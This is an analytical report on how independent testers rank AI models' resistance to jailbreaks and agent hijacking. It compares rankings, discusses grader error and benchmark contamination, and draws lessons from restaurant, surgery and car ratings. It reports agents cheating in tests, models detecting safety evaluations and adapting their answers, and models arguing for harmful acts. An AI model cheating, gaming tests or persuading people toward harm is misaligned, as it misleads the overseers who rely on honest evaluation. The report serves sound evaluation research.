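Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan founder and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and then became chair of its safety and security committee, which oversees the safety of OpenAI's model releases. OpenAI's models have since had the four lowest rates of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, and GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break in the November contest. Kolter's role at OpenAI gives him an obvious interest in these results, whether or not he had any part in producing them.

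The tracker's results make it unlikely that Gray Swan routinely hides its customers' failures. Google DeepMind is a customer and a sponsor, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst rate of cheating. NVIDIA is a partner, and its Nemotron model came last in the November contest and did extremely badly on agent hijacking. The results are less reassuring about OpenAI, because Gray Swan could favor OpenAI and still treat the other companies fairly. The best reassurance about OpenAI comes from testers without Gray Swan's tie to it. FAR.AI, for example, found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

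Customers could also do better without any favoritism. A developer that pays Gray Swan to attack its model before release can fix whatever Gray Swan finds. If the model then does well on the public tracker, it may be safer, or its developer may just have learned what Gray Swan's attacks look like. Testing the same models against another company's unpublished attacks would help distinguish these explanations. If the customers' advantage shrank sharply, familiarity with Gray Swan's attacks would be the more likely one.

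NVIDIA and Microsoft helped Artificial Analysis write the list of risks behind the Safety Index, with support from more than 20 other organizations. Several of the partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, AI21, NAVER and Nous Research, make AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not partners. The partners also include security companies that would benefit from alarming results, so the partners don't all have the same interests.

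A partner can influence a ranking like this without seeing or changing any scores. It could argue for including one type of harm in the first version and delaying another, and its own model might happen to do well on the type included. Some partners have gone further and supplied tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate index of how well AI agents find and fix software flaws, using benchmarks that included contributions from its partners. The launch partners included NVIDIA and IBM, which also make models.

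### Protection against bias

Gray Swan has the most explicit policy of the four companies. Faisal reports that the company says it pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. This stops developers from buying a public test directly, although some of the money presumably comes from the private tests they buy. The policy can do little about a founder's seat on a developer's board. The usual remedies are to disclose the seat beside the results and to keep the founder away from decisions about that developer's models.

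Gray Swan also promises to publish every result, which matters because a tester could otherwise protect a customer by hiding a bad score. The promise is weaker than it sounds because Gray Swan doesn't run every benchmark on every model. It has reports on 78 models, but only 54 have chemical and biological results and only 20 have cheating results. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. There may be practical reasons for the gaps, but a fixed list of benchmarks for every new model would give Gray Swan less room to choose which tests to run.

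Openness is harder because it conflicts with keeping the test secure. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, as CAISI does, so outsiders can't check whether an item is fair to every model. Gray Swan also releases the resulting data for anyone to reuse, lists its corrections, and invites readers to report errors. Four of the five parts of the Safety Index come from public benchmarks, so outsiders can inspect the original requests, but a developer that wants a better score can inspect them too.

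All four companies can test publicly available models without a developer's permission, so they have some independence that private evaluators lack. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence. Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to allowing such evaluations would create meaningful oversight. A developer that decides who may test its models can decline to invite a critic back more easily than it can stop that critic from buying ordinary access, although it can ban accounts that send too many harmful requests.

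The other protection is that several companies test many of the same developers' models, so a badly skewed ranking should stand out. This works best when the testers are independent of one another, but Cisco, Gray Swan and Scale (the company behind FORTRESS) all supported the work on the Artificial Analysis index.

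## How far the rankings agree and what they can show

If testers with different interests rank the same developers in the same order, one tester's bias can't explain the result. But these testers rarely test the same models in the same way. The table compares the main tests described so far and adds *A Safety Report*, in which Ma, Wang and colleagues attacked five models with several methods in 2026.

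| Comparison | Tested | Attack and sample | Grader and measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | 6 models | Automated rewording of 50 requests | Program and people: any wording that worked | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| CAISI, September 2025 | 7 models | One common jailbreak | Share of malicious requests answered | Four American models | Three DeepSeek models |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | 5 models, no Claude | Several methods, some multi-turn | Worst-case share of safe answers | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
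| CCDH and CNN, March 2026 | 10 apps | No jailbreak, 72 answers each | Researchers: help a user could act on | Claude | Perplexity |
| Conley and Chang, single-turn | 15 models | 2,006 prompts each | Cisco's labels: share of prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nova Micro |
| Conley and Chang, multi-turn | 15 models | About 466 attacks each | Cisco's labels: share of attacks | Nova 2 Lite | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off |
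| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 companies | 37 indicators | Seven experts: letter grades | Anthropic | Mistral |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | 4 models | 1,500 combinations, 360 requests | AI model: success on 75% of a field's requests | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
| F5, August 2026 | 31 models | Common jailbreaks | Score weighted by severity and difficulty | Claude Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 |
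| GAO, November 2026 | 4 apps | Common techniques, one run each | Investigators: a viable plan | Not named | Not named |
| Gray Swan contest, November 2026 | 24 models | Paid contestants | Share of attempts that worked | GPT-6.1 Terra | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

The GAO's anonymous results can't confirm or contradict the others.

### Does Anthropic always win and xAI always lose?

Anthropic comes first, alone or tied, in five of the eleven rows, and a Grok model comes last in four. The next table compares the four developers that testers include most often, as a check on whether this pattern depends on the method.

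| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI: universal jailbreaks among 1,500 combinations | 0 | 0 | 249 | 448 |
| Cisco: single-turn attack success rate | 2.19% | 2.74% | 18.10% | 23.98% |
| Cisco: multi-turn attack success rate | 11.16% | 24.68% | 73.35% | 43.47% |
| HELM Safety: average, higher is better | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Future of Life Institute: grade | C+ | C | C | F |
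| Gray Swan: share of runs in which the agent cheated | Among the seven lowest | 0.8% | 8.0% | 50.9% |
| F5: latest score, higher is better | 98.00 | 93.21 | Not in top ten | 93.31 |

The Cisco rows cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on. Gray Swan's figures are for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon, and Grok 4.7. Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

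Anthropic beats xAI in every row, so that part of the pattern doesn't depend on one method. Anthropic and OpenAI also take the top two places outright in five of the seven rows, and in a sixth OpenAI's letter grade ties with Google's for second place. If the order were random, they would take the top two places in only about one row in six. (The rows aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses HELM scores in its grades, for example.)

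Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much less certain. OpenAI did slightly better on HELM Safety, and the four models that cheated least were all OpenAI's. In Cisco's single-turn test, two equally robust models would about a quarter of the time show a gap as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The multi-turn gap looks bigger but depends on which models one compares. GPT-5.4 Mini, at 12.18%, did better than Claude Opus 4.6, at 16.20% (lower is better).

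Some of Anthropic's lead may also come from over-refusal, which FAR.AI and Cisco didn't measure. A model that refuses many harmless prompts is more likely to refuse dangerous ones too. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026 and about 57% by early November.

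xAI's last place depends on the model and its settings. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast did better than Gemini 3 Pro against Cisco's multi-turn attacks, and with reasoning off it did worse. Grok 4.7 is third on the latest board from F5 Labs, ahead of four of the six Claude models in the top ten.

### Models that change places

GPT-5.4 ranks fourth on F5's latest board but is the riskiest of the 26 models in 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, which score models against attacks that researchers have confirmed. 0DIN's attacks succeeded 492 times out of 1,385 against GPT-5.4 (36%) and 465 times against Grok 4.20 (34%). Chance could easily produce the gap between the two models, but it can't explain why GPT-5.4 is near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other.

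0DIN also ranks the five most jailbroken model families over six months. Grok is first, followed by Google's Flash, Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet, and then GPT. So GPT is the least jailbroken of these five, even though GPT-5.4 is the riskiest single model. A critic of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI could find support on the same page.

Meta's app changes position even more between rankings. In the McGill University audit, only 5% of attacks on it succeeded, the best result of any app. In CCDH's test, it helped in 97% of answers, the second-worst result of ten. Both results could be right, because Meta's filter blocks conversations that look like attacks, while CCDH's invented teenagers mostly asked for maps, addresses and shops. A filter for obviously harmful text would probably let those questions through.

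Two Chinese models also change places between F5's ranking and CAISI's assessment. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.2 24th for security in August, two places below DeepSeek V4-Pro, yet CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 probably easier to hijack than GLM-5.2. F5's score covers requests from the user, while hijacking comes from material the agent reads, so a model could be better at resisting one than the other.

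Results agree much more closely when one team uses two methods. FAR.AI compared its random combinations of techniques with its expert's choices, across five fields for both Grok and Gemini. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This shows that FAR.AI's result doesn't depend on whether the techniques were combined by an expert or at random. But both searches used the same techniques, requests and grader, so another team might get a different result.

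### Rates that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. In their medical example, 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, and a bigger trial wouldn't help, because the percentages would still cover different lengths of time.

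They set two conditions for a fair comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity well. A test can meet the first condition and fail the second if its requests aren't really harmful or its grader makes mistakes.

The rates in this report often fail the first condition. Gray Swan puts the chance that one attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at 2.9%. Cisco counted a request as broken if any wording worked, and its attack could probably try 240 of them. If GPT-6.2 Astra faced 240 independent attempts, each with a 2.9% chance, at least one would succeed with probability

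1 − (1 − 0.029)^240 ≈ 99.9%.

The true figure would be lower for real attempts. Even so, models with results of 2.9% and 100% could be much closer in safety than in their test results.

Counting the best of many tries also makes the result depend on how a model's failures are spread across requests. A model that answers each request occasionally will look much worse than one that always answers the same few.

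Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they put 100 requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose steadily with temperature, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. Someone who read only the second rate would think a higher temperature made the model much less safe on any given try.

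A model's name may not identify which version a tester measured, either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions built on the same underlying model. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, an early version rarely refused one set of harmful requests. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. A tester could therefore have accurately reported a refusal rate near 0% or of 100% for "GPT-6.2 Astra", depending on the version tested.

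These objections apply most strongly to comparisons between numbers from different tests. A single test usually puts the same requests to every model, with the same number of tries, which removes most of the problem. A tester can remove more of it by publishing the rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries, naming the exact model version and filters, and repeating the test on different days.

### Answers that comply but don't help

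A grader can make two models look different even on the same test. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, because they often counted an answer as harmful if the model had agreed to help, even if the help was poor. Jailbreaks that got past a model's training also tended to make it less capable, so it would agree to a dangerous request and then answer badly. The StrongREJECT grader scores both willingness and ability, and matched human judgments better than the alternatives.

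FAR.AI's grader works similarly. Newer models seem to lose almost none of their ability when jailbroken, so empty answers are a smaller problem for the strongest models than they were in 2024. They can still distort comparisons between strong and weak models.

Mistakes do the most damage to a ranking when they fall unevenly on different models. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the tester reports will be, on average,

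tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet it reports a rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. It follows that the grader catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Reporting only the grader's overall accuracy would hide this difference in its errors.

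This happens with real models too. Two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual refusals for harmful answers, but rarely made that mistake with other models. AI graders can also favor their own output. FAR.AI used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to grade every model, so this bias could have helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI published enough data to check its grader's accuracy. Its staff first thought that five of 100 answers from the earlier GPT-5.5 were successful jailbreaks, all of which the grader had missed. After a second, blind review, they decided that none was. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader missed 24.7% of the successes and counted 4.6% of the failures as successes. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 23.0% and under 3%. If both models had a true success rate of 50%, the grader would report about 40% for Gemini and between 38% and 40% for Grok. Grading errors of this size can't explain the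 large gap between Google's and xAI's results.

Other testers could publish the same figures for each model they rank. Readers could then correct a reported rate m with

α ≈ (m − f) / (t − f).

With FAR.AI's overall error rates, a reported 40% would become about 51%. Conley and Chang, by contrast, used labels that Cisco's testing process had already assigned and didn't recheck them.

### Do safer scores just mean smarter models?

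Conley and Chang warn that safety scores often rise with general ability. They base this on Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024), which compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many scores also rose with the computing power used in training. The title refers to presenting such gains as progress on safety, when a more capable model may simply understand the questions better.

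Ren and colleagues found this for only some kinds of test. According to Conley and Chang's summary, scores against fixed attacks rose with ability, while scores against attacks that adapt to the model had little relation to ability. That would make FAR.AI's fixed combinations and Cisco's single messages more suspect than Cisco's multi-turn attacks.

The 2026 rankings, including some that use fixed attacks, fit the theory poorly. On F5's leaderboard, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 did much better on ability than on security. In Cisco's multi-turn test, GPT-5.4 was easier to break than its two smaller versions.

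In F5's latest top ten, too, there is no sign that the security score is just another measure of ability. Claude Sonnet 5 has the best security score and scores 23.2% for capability, while Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest capability score, 57.6%, and ranks eighth for security. The rank correlation between the two scores across the ten models is about −0.45. However, ten models picked for their high security are a poor sample, and chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in five.

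So capability doesn't explain the order very well, though it may still explain some improvement over time. A tester can separate the two by fitting a line that predicts each model's safety score S from its capability C:

S = a + bC + e.

The remainder e is how much safer or less safe the model is than others of similar ability. If a new model's S rises but its e doesn't, its developer has probably made the model more capable without improving its safeguards.

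### How a published test wears out

HarmBench's requests have been public since 2024, so any developer can train a model to refuse them. Grok's score on plain HarmBench requests rose from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.91 for Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, including ten for biology. These results could mean that xAI trained Grok on the test requests, or that it taught Grok to refuse plain harmful requests in general without making it better at resisting jailbreaks.

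Testing Grok on new requests of the same kind would help to decide between these explanations. If it refused them as often as the old ones, it would have learned something general, whereas a sharp drop in its score would mean it had learned to refuse only the requests on the list.

Ma and colleagues show that a model can score well on a familiar safety test and still give many unsafe answers under attack. Most of the five models they tested did well when asked plainly for harmful help, including on StrongREJECT's requests. Under the attacks, no model's worst-case share of safe answers was above 85%. The share was 82% for GPT-5.2, 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

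Known attacks also become less useful as tests over time, so FAR.AI rewrote most of the techniques it collected. A tester who reuses a famous jailbreak a year later may learn only whether the developer has read about it. Blocking that jailbreak is a real improvement, but a small one if a reworded version still works.

Private test items like Gray Swan's stay out of training data, and Gray Swan's contests keep supplying new attacks. A tester with private items could publish the old ones when it replaces them, so outsiders could check past results without spoiling the next test.

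Hiding the questions doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. According to *AI safety*, a news feed from AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

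The institute's figure comes from tests of how a model behaves when it acts on its own, and the effect of recognition on a jailbreak score is less clear. A model that recognizes a likely test might refuse more and so look safer than it is. It might also treat the request as harmless and answer more freely. Developers want a model to be suspicious of a request for a nerve agent whether or not it is a test. Recognition becomes a problem if the model refuses requests that look like a test and answers the same requests when they look like ordinary work.

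More realistic tests reduce this risk. CCDH's testers typed a believable conversation into the apps that teenagers use, whereas FAR.AI sent 360 requests through developer interfaces in hundreds of odd formats, which no ordinary user would do. But believable conversations take a lot of work to write, and CCDH had only 72 answers per chatbot, while FAR.AI's first round alone used 60,000 prompts per model. Testers who can read a model's reasoning can also compare how often it refuses when it mentions a test and when it doesn't. This won't catch a model that recognizes the test without mentioning it.

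### What a headline supports

A headline that reads "Model X failed 100% of tests" doesn't mean that the model helps whoever asks. If the tester worked as Cisco probably did with DeepSeek-R1, one successful attempt per request was enough to count as a failure, so the model could have refused 239 of every 240 messages and still failed every test.

The tester did find a way to get an answer to every request on the list. Even a badly designed test can prove that a model's safeguards are breakable, because one real success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this use of testing from their criticism for that reason. A business should therefore not rely on Model X's refusals alone.

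Whether Model X is worse than its rivals depends on how they did in the same test. If the next model scored 96% on 50 requests, as Llama did, the reader has learned almost nothing about which to choose. If a rival scored 26%, the difference is probably real for that kind of attack, and it could become much more convincing if a second tester found it using other attacks. F5 and FAR.AI both found that Claude Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better than Grok 4.5, and their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

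Parents also can't tell from the headline whether the app is safe for a teenager, since the tester may have used the model without the app's filters. The headline doesn't show whether the answers would have worked either, and it may not describe the model people use now. F5's score for xAI's flagship rose by 48 points within months, and SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

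The headline "Model X passed every test" deserves more doubt than a report that the model failed one. A single successful attack proves that a jailbreak exists, but a model that resists 1,500 attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

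## How public ratings changed firms in other industries

Even an imperfect ranking could make AI safer if low-ranked developers responded to it. Restaurants, hospitals, polluters and carmakers have had public ratings for much longer than AI developers, and economists have studied how these businesses reacted.

A ranking can put customer pressure on a firm to improve, but only if customers see the score, care about it and can switch to a rival. The firm must also be able to raise its score at an acceptable cost. Finally, raising the score must require making the product better, or the firm may improve only the score.

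### A café decides whether to buy a fridge

Suppose an inspector gives a café a B because its fridge is too warm. The café has 1,000 regular customers, who each bring in $50 of profit a year. Forty percent of them see the grade, half of those care, and half of those who care have another café nearby. A new fridge would cost $3,000 a year and earn the café an A.

Let N be the number of customers, s the share who see the grade, c the share of those who care, w the share of those who can switch, m the yearly profit per customer and F the yearly cost of the fix. The fix pays for itself if

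N × s × c × w × m > F.

The café stands to lose 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100 customers, or $5,000 a year, so it buys the fridge. If the grade hangs in a dark corner where only 20% of customers see it, the café stands to lose $2,500, which is less than the fridge costs, so it doesn't buy the fridge.

Because the shares are multiplied together, one very low share is enough to remove the pressure, however high the others are. The formula also doesn't show whether the food gets safer. If the inspector always came on a Monday, the café could rent a cold fridge every Monday for much less than $3,000, get its A, and keep selling warm milk for the rest of the week.

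### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card immediately, while others required it later or left it voluntary.

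*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspection scores with tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once display was mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more in annual sales than a B. Average inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.

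Some of that increase came from lenient inspectors. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Jin and Leslie therefore counted something inspectors couldn't influence, hospital admissions for illnesses that nearly always come from food. They compared these admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive problems. Mandatory cards seemed to cut the food-related admissions by 20%.

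Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

But the drop probably had another cause. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. Cases were already falling before Los Angeles introduced its grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When the team applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades that year, they found much the same apparent effect.

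Compared with the rest of Southern California, Los Angeles had no extra fall in food-related admissions. The estimate is imprecise enough that a true fall of up to about 18% would still fit the data. This comparison therefore removes the evidence for a health benefit without ruling one out.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline still appears when Los Angeles is compared with central and Northern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have influenced restaurants elsewhere in Southern California. Such influence can't explain why cases were falling before 1998, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of it when they tested for it. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners evidently cared about the grades and restaurants got better grades, but it's uncertain whether the food became safer.

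A later project in San Francisco suggests that a grade's effect depends heavily on where people see it. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, putting the city's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

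Unreliable grades weaken the incentive to improve, because a restaurant that cleans its kitchen may still get a harsher inspector next time. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work that concluded New York's inspectors differed enough to undermine the city's restaurant grades.

### Surgeons and their healthier patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Surgeons could improve their death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that the adjustment misses. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

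Early studies found large improvements in New York, but they looked only at people who had the operation. If surgeons had started choosing healthier patients, the results would have improved even if care had not. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore also followed elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit.

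The patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those in other states, measured by the hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients did not become healthier, so the change came from which patients surgeons chose to operate on. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

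The report cards did some good. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them, and healthier heart attack patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards harmed patients on balance, at least in the short run.

A surgical death rate leaves out the patients whom surgeons turned away. The closest equivalent in AI is over-refusal, in which a model wrongly refuses users such as chemists and security staff. A ranking that doesn't measure over-refusal leaves out those users.

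### Polluters with poor ratings

Ratings can also work through investors. KLD Research and Analytics, a pioneer of socially responsible investing, rated companies on their environmental records so that investors could favor the responsible ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) predicted that poor ratings would most affect firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

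Firms with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). Emissions are a more direct measure of firms' behavior than an improved score. Part of the difference may reflect how much pollution each firm had left to cut. Later research by Sharkey and Bromley (2015), who also studied KLD's ratings, suggests that a rating can influence a firm's peers as well.

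This is the most encouraging of the four cases for anyone who ranks AI models, because firms responded to the ratings even though most of the people who breathed their factories' fumes were neither customers nor shareholders.

### Cars that protect the driver

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, began rating cars in frontal crash tests in 1995. *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022) isolated the effect of the tests by using the year each vehicle was redesigned. Carmakers responded to the tests by building safer cars, and consumers bought more of the highly rated ones. The study estimates a benefit of at least $3,000 per vehicle and 1,650 fewer deaths a year.

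The institute's own estimate is similar. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* credits the tests with saving 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, or about 1,860 a year. It assumes that the share of cars good enough to pass each test would never have risen without that test. Carmakers would surely have made some of those improvements anyway, so the figure is probably somewhat high.

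It's less clear that the pressure came from buyers. *Crash test dummies* found that neither market shares nor share prices moved when NBC's *Dateline* broadcast the institute's tests. The ratings were informative, since they closely tracked injury claims among cars of the same class. Perhaps buyers ignore a television program but look up ratings when they need a car. Carmakers may also redesign a car because they fear the effect of a bad rating, even if that effect would be small.

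The institute's "small overlap" test, in which only a front corner of the car takes the impact, shows how closely carmakers can tailor their designs to a test. The institute ran the test on the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver. Thirteen carmakers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of those earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016).

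In *Small overlap gap* (2016), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported crash tests on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for protecting the driver. Only one protected the passenger equally well, and the others ranged from poor to acceptable. The institute then introduced a passenger-side test, and many of the first cars in it had improved passenger airbags, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). An engineer at the institute said that some manufacturers had clearly "been paying attention" to the earlier research.

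The original test led to better protection for drivers, but cars improved mostly on the side it measured. An AI developer could similarly block the jailbreaks in a well-known test without blocking others.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

An individual can switch to a rival's chatbot in a minute, but switching is harder for a business that has built its software around one model. FAR.AI's results show that stronger safeguards are possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had them, but FAR.AI also reported that the strongest took more than a year of work.

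Getting users to see the score is a bigger problem. Testers mostly publish on their own websites, and developers don't have to display a grade where their chatbots' users will see it. A developer can also often find another ranking that makes its model look better, whereas a Los Angeles restaurant had one official grade.

AI models most clearly fail the condition that buyers care. A dirty kitchen gives the diner food poisoning, but when a jailbroken model helps someone plan an attack, the victims are mostly other people and the user gets the help he wanted. Some customers prefer a model that refuses less, many of them for honest reasons. The café would face a similar problem if the cold fridge spoiled the taste of the cakes and drove away 50 other customers. Its gain would fall from $5,000 to $2,500, so it would keep the warm fridge.

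Car safety ratings similarly omit the danger a car poses to people outside it. A heavier car better protects its occupants, but in a collision an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. The main American crash ratings leave out weight. Including it would make them more accurate about the buyer's own safety, but Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, estimate that it would also lead people to buy heavier cars, at an immediate cost to others of up to $215 million in traffic deaths.

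Agent hijacking differs from most jailbreaks because the victim is often the customer, whose agent gives away login codes or private data. A company also has a reason to avoid a model that might embarrass it in front of its own customers. If rankings influence developers by affecting what buyers choose, developers should respond faster to bad scores on hijacking tests than to bad scores on tests of whether a model helps with chemical weapons.

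When a test measures whether models give help with weapons, most of the pressure on developers would have to come from people who aren't seeking that help, such as investors, employees, parents and governments. This is possible, since polluters responded to ratings written for investors. But the investors KLD wrote for had already decided to avoid irresponsible companies, and it's unclear how many AI investors would sell their shares over a poor jailbreak score.

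## What AI developers changed after poor results

A developer could ignore a bad result if customers put little pressure on developers to stop models from helping with weapons. Some developers clearly didn't, but it is hard to tell which changes they made because of a test. The best evidence is a developer's statement that a test led to a fix, because the developer knows why it made the fix. A change that follows a test and fits its findings is weaker evidence, since the developer may have planned it anyway. Timing alone is very weak evidence, because large developers release models and safety documents so often that some will follow a bad result by chance.

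### FAR.AI's persuasion tests

Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a serious crime. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade someone else to commit one, and many agreed without a jailbreak.

The test, which the team ran for FAR.AI, covers 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions (cake is better than pie) to calls for kidnapping. The model being tested argues for a statement. A second AI model plays a user who starts with some level of belief in it, and a third decides whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Kowal and colleagues counted attempts instead of successes because it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot could recruit real people to a terrorist group.

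On the clearly harmful statements, even the cautious Claude Opus 4 tried to persuade the user about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so more than half the time. The accompanying paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), reports that GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 74% in a check with five graders and two simulated users. The choice of grader therefore affects the measured rate, but not enough to explain the later drop.

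FAR.AI sent an earlier version of the work to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2025, the latest Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme harm at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions. In preliminary tests, the new GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 almost never did so.

The evidence that FAR.AI's disclosure caused these changes is strongest for Google. Kowal and colleagues report that Google "quickly started work" on the problem when FAR.AI disclosed the findings. This is FAR.AI's account, not Google's, but it describes a specific response. In its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI credits this disclosure and its separate tests of GPT-5 with fixes at OpenAI and Google. It doesn't say which test led to which fix or claim that the persuasion results changed Claude. FAR.AI also used the newsletter to ask for donations, so it had a reason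 to describe its influence generously.

Six months later, Google's improvement had disappeared. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still almost never argued for clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so 35% of the time.

Perhaps the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models had just become more cautious about everything. One way to check is to compare the statements FAR.AI was most worried about with other statements:

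extra fall = fall on clearly harmful statements − fall on comparison statements.

GPT-4o argued for clearly harmful statements about 64% of the time, while OpenAI's later model GPT-5.1 did so under 10% of the time, a fall of at least 54 points. GPT-5.1 also refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control 15% to 20% of the time, which earlier models had almost never done. The fall on harmful statements was at least 34 points larger than this rise in refusals, so a general increase in caution probably doesn't fully explain it. But OpenAI may have planned to train its new model against incitement regardless of the test results, and any such effort would start with the worst requests.

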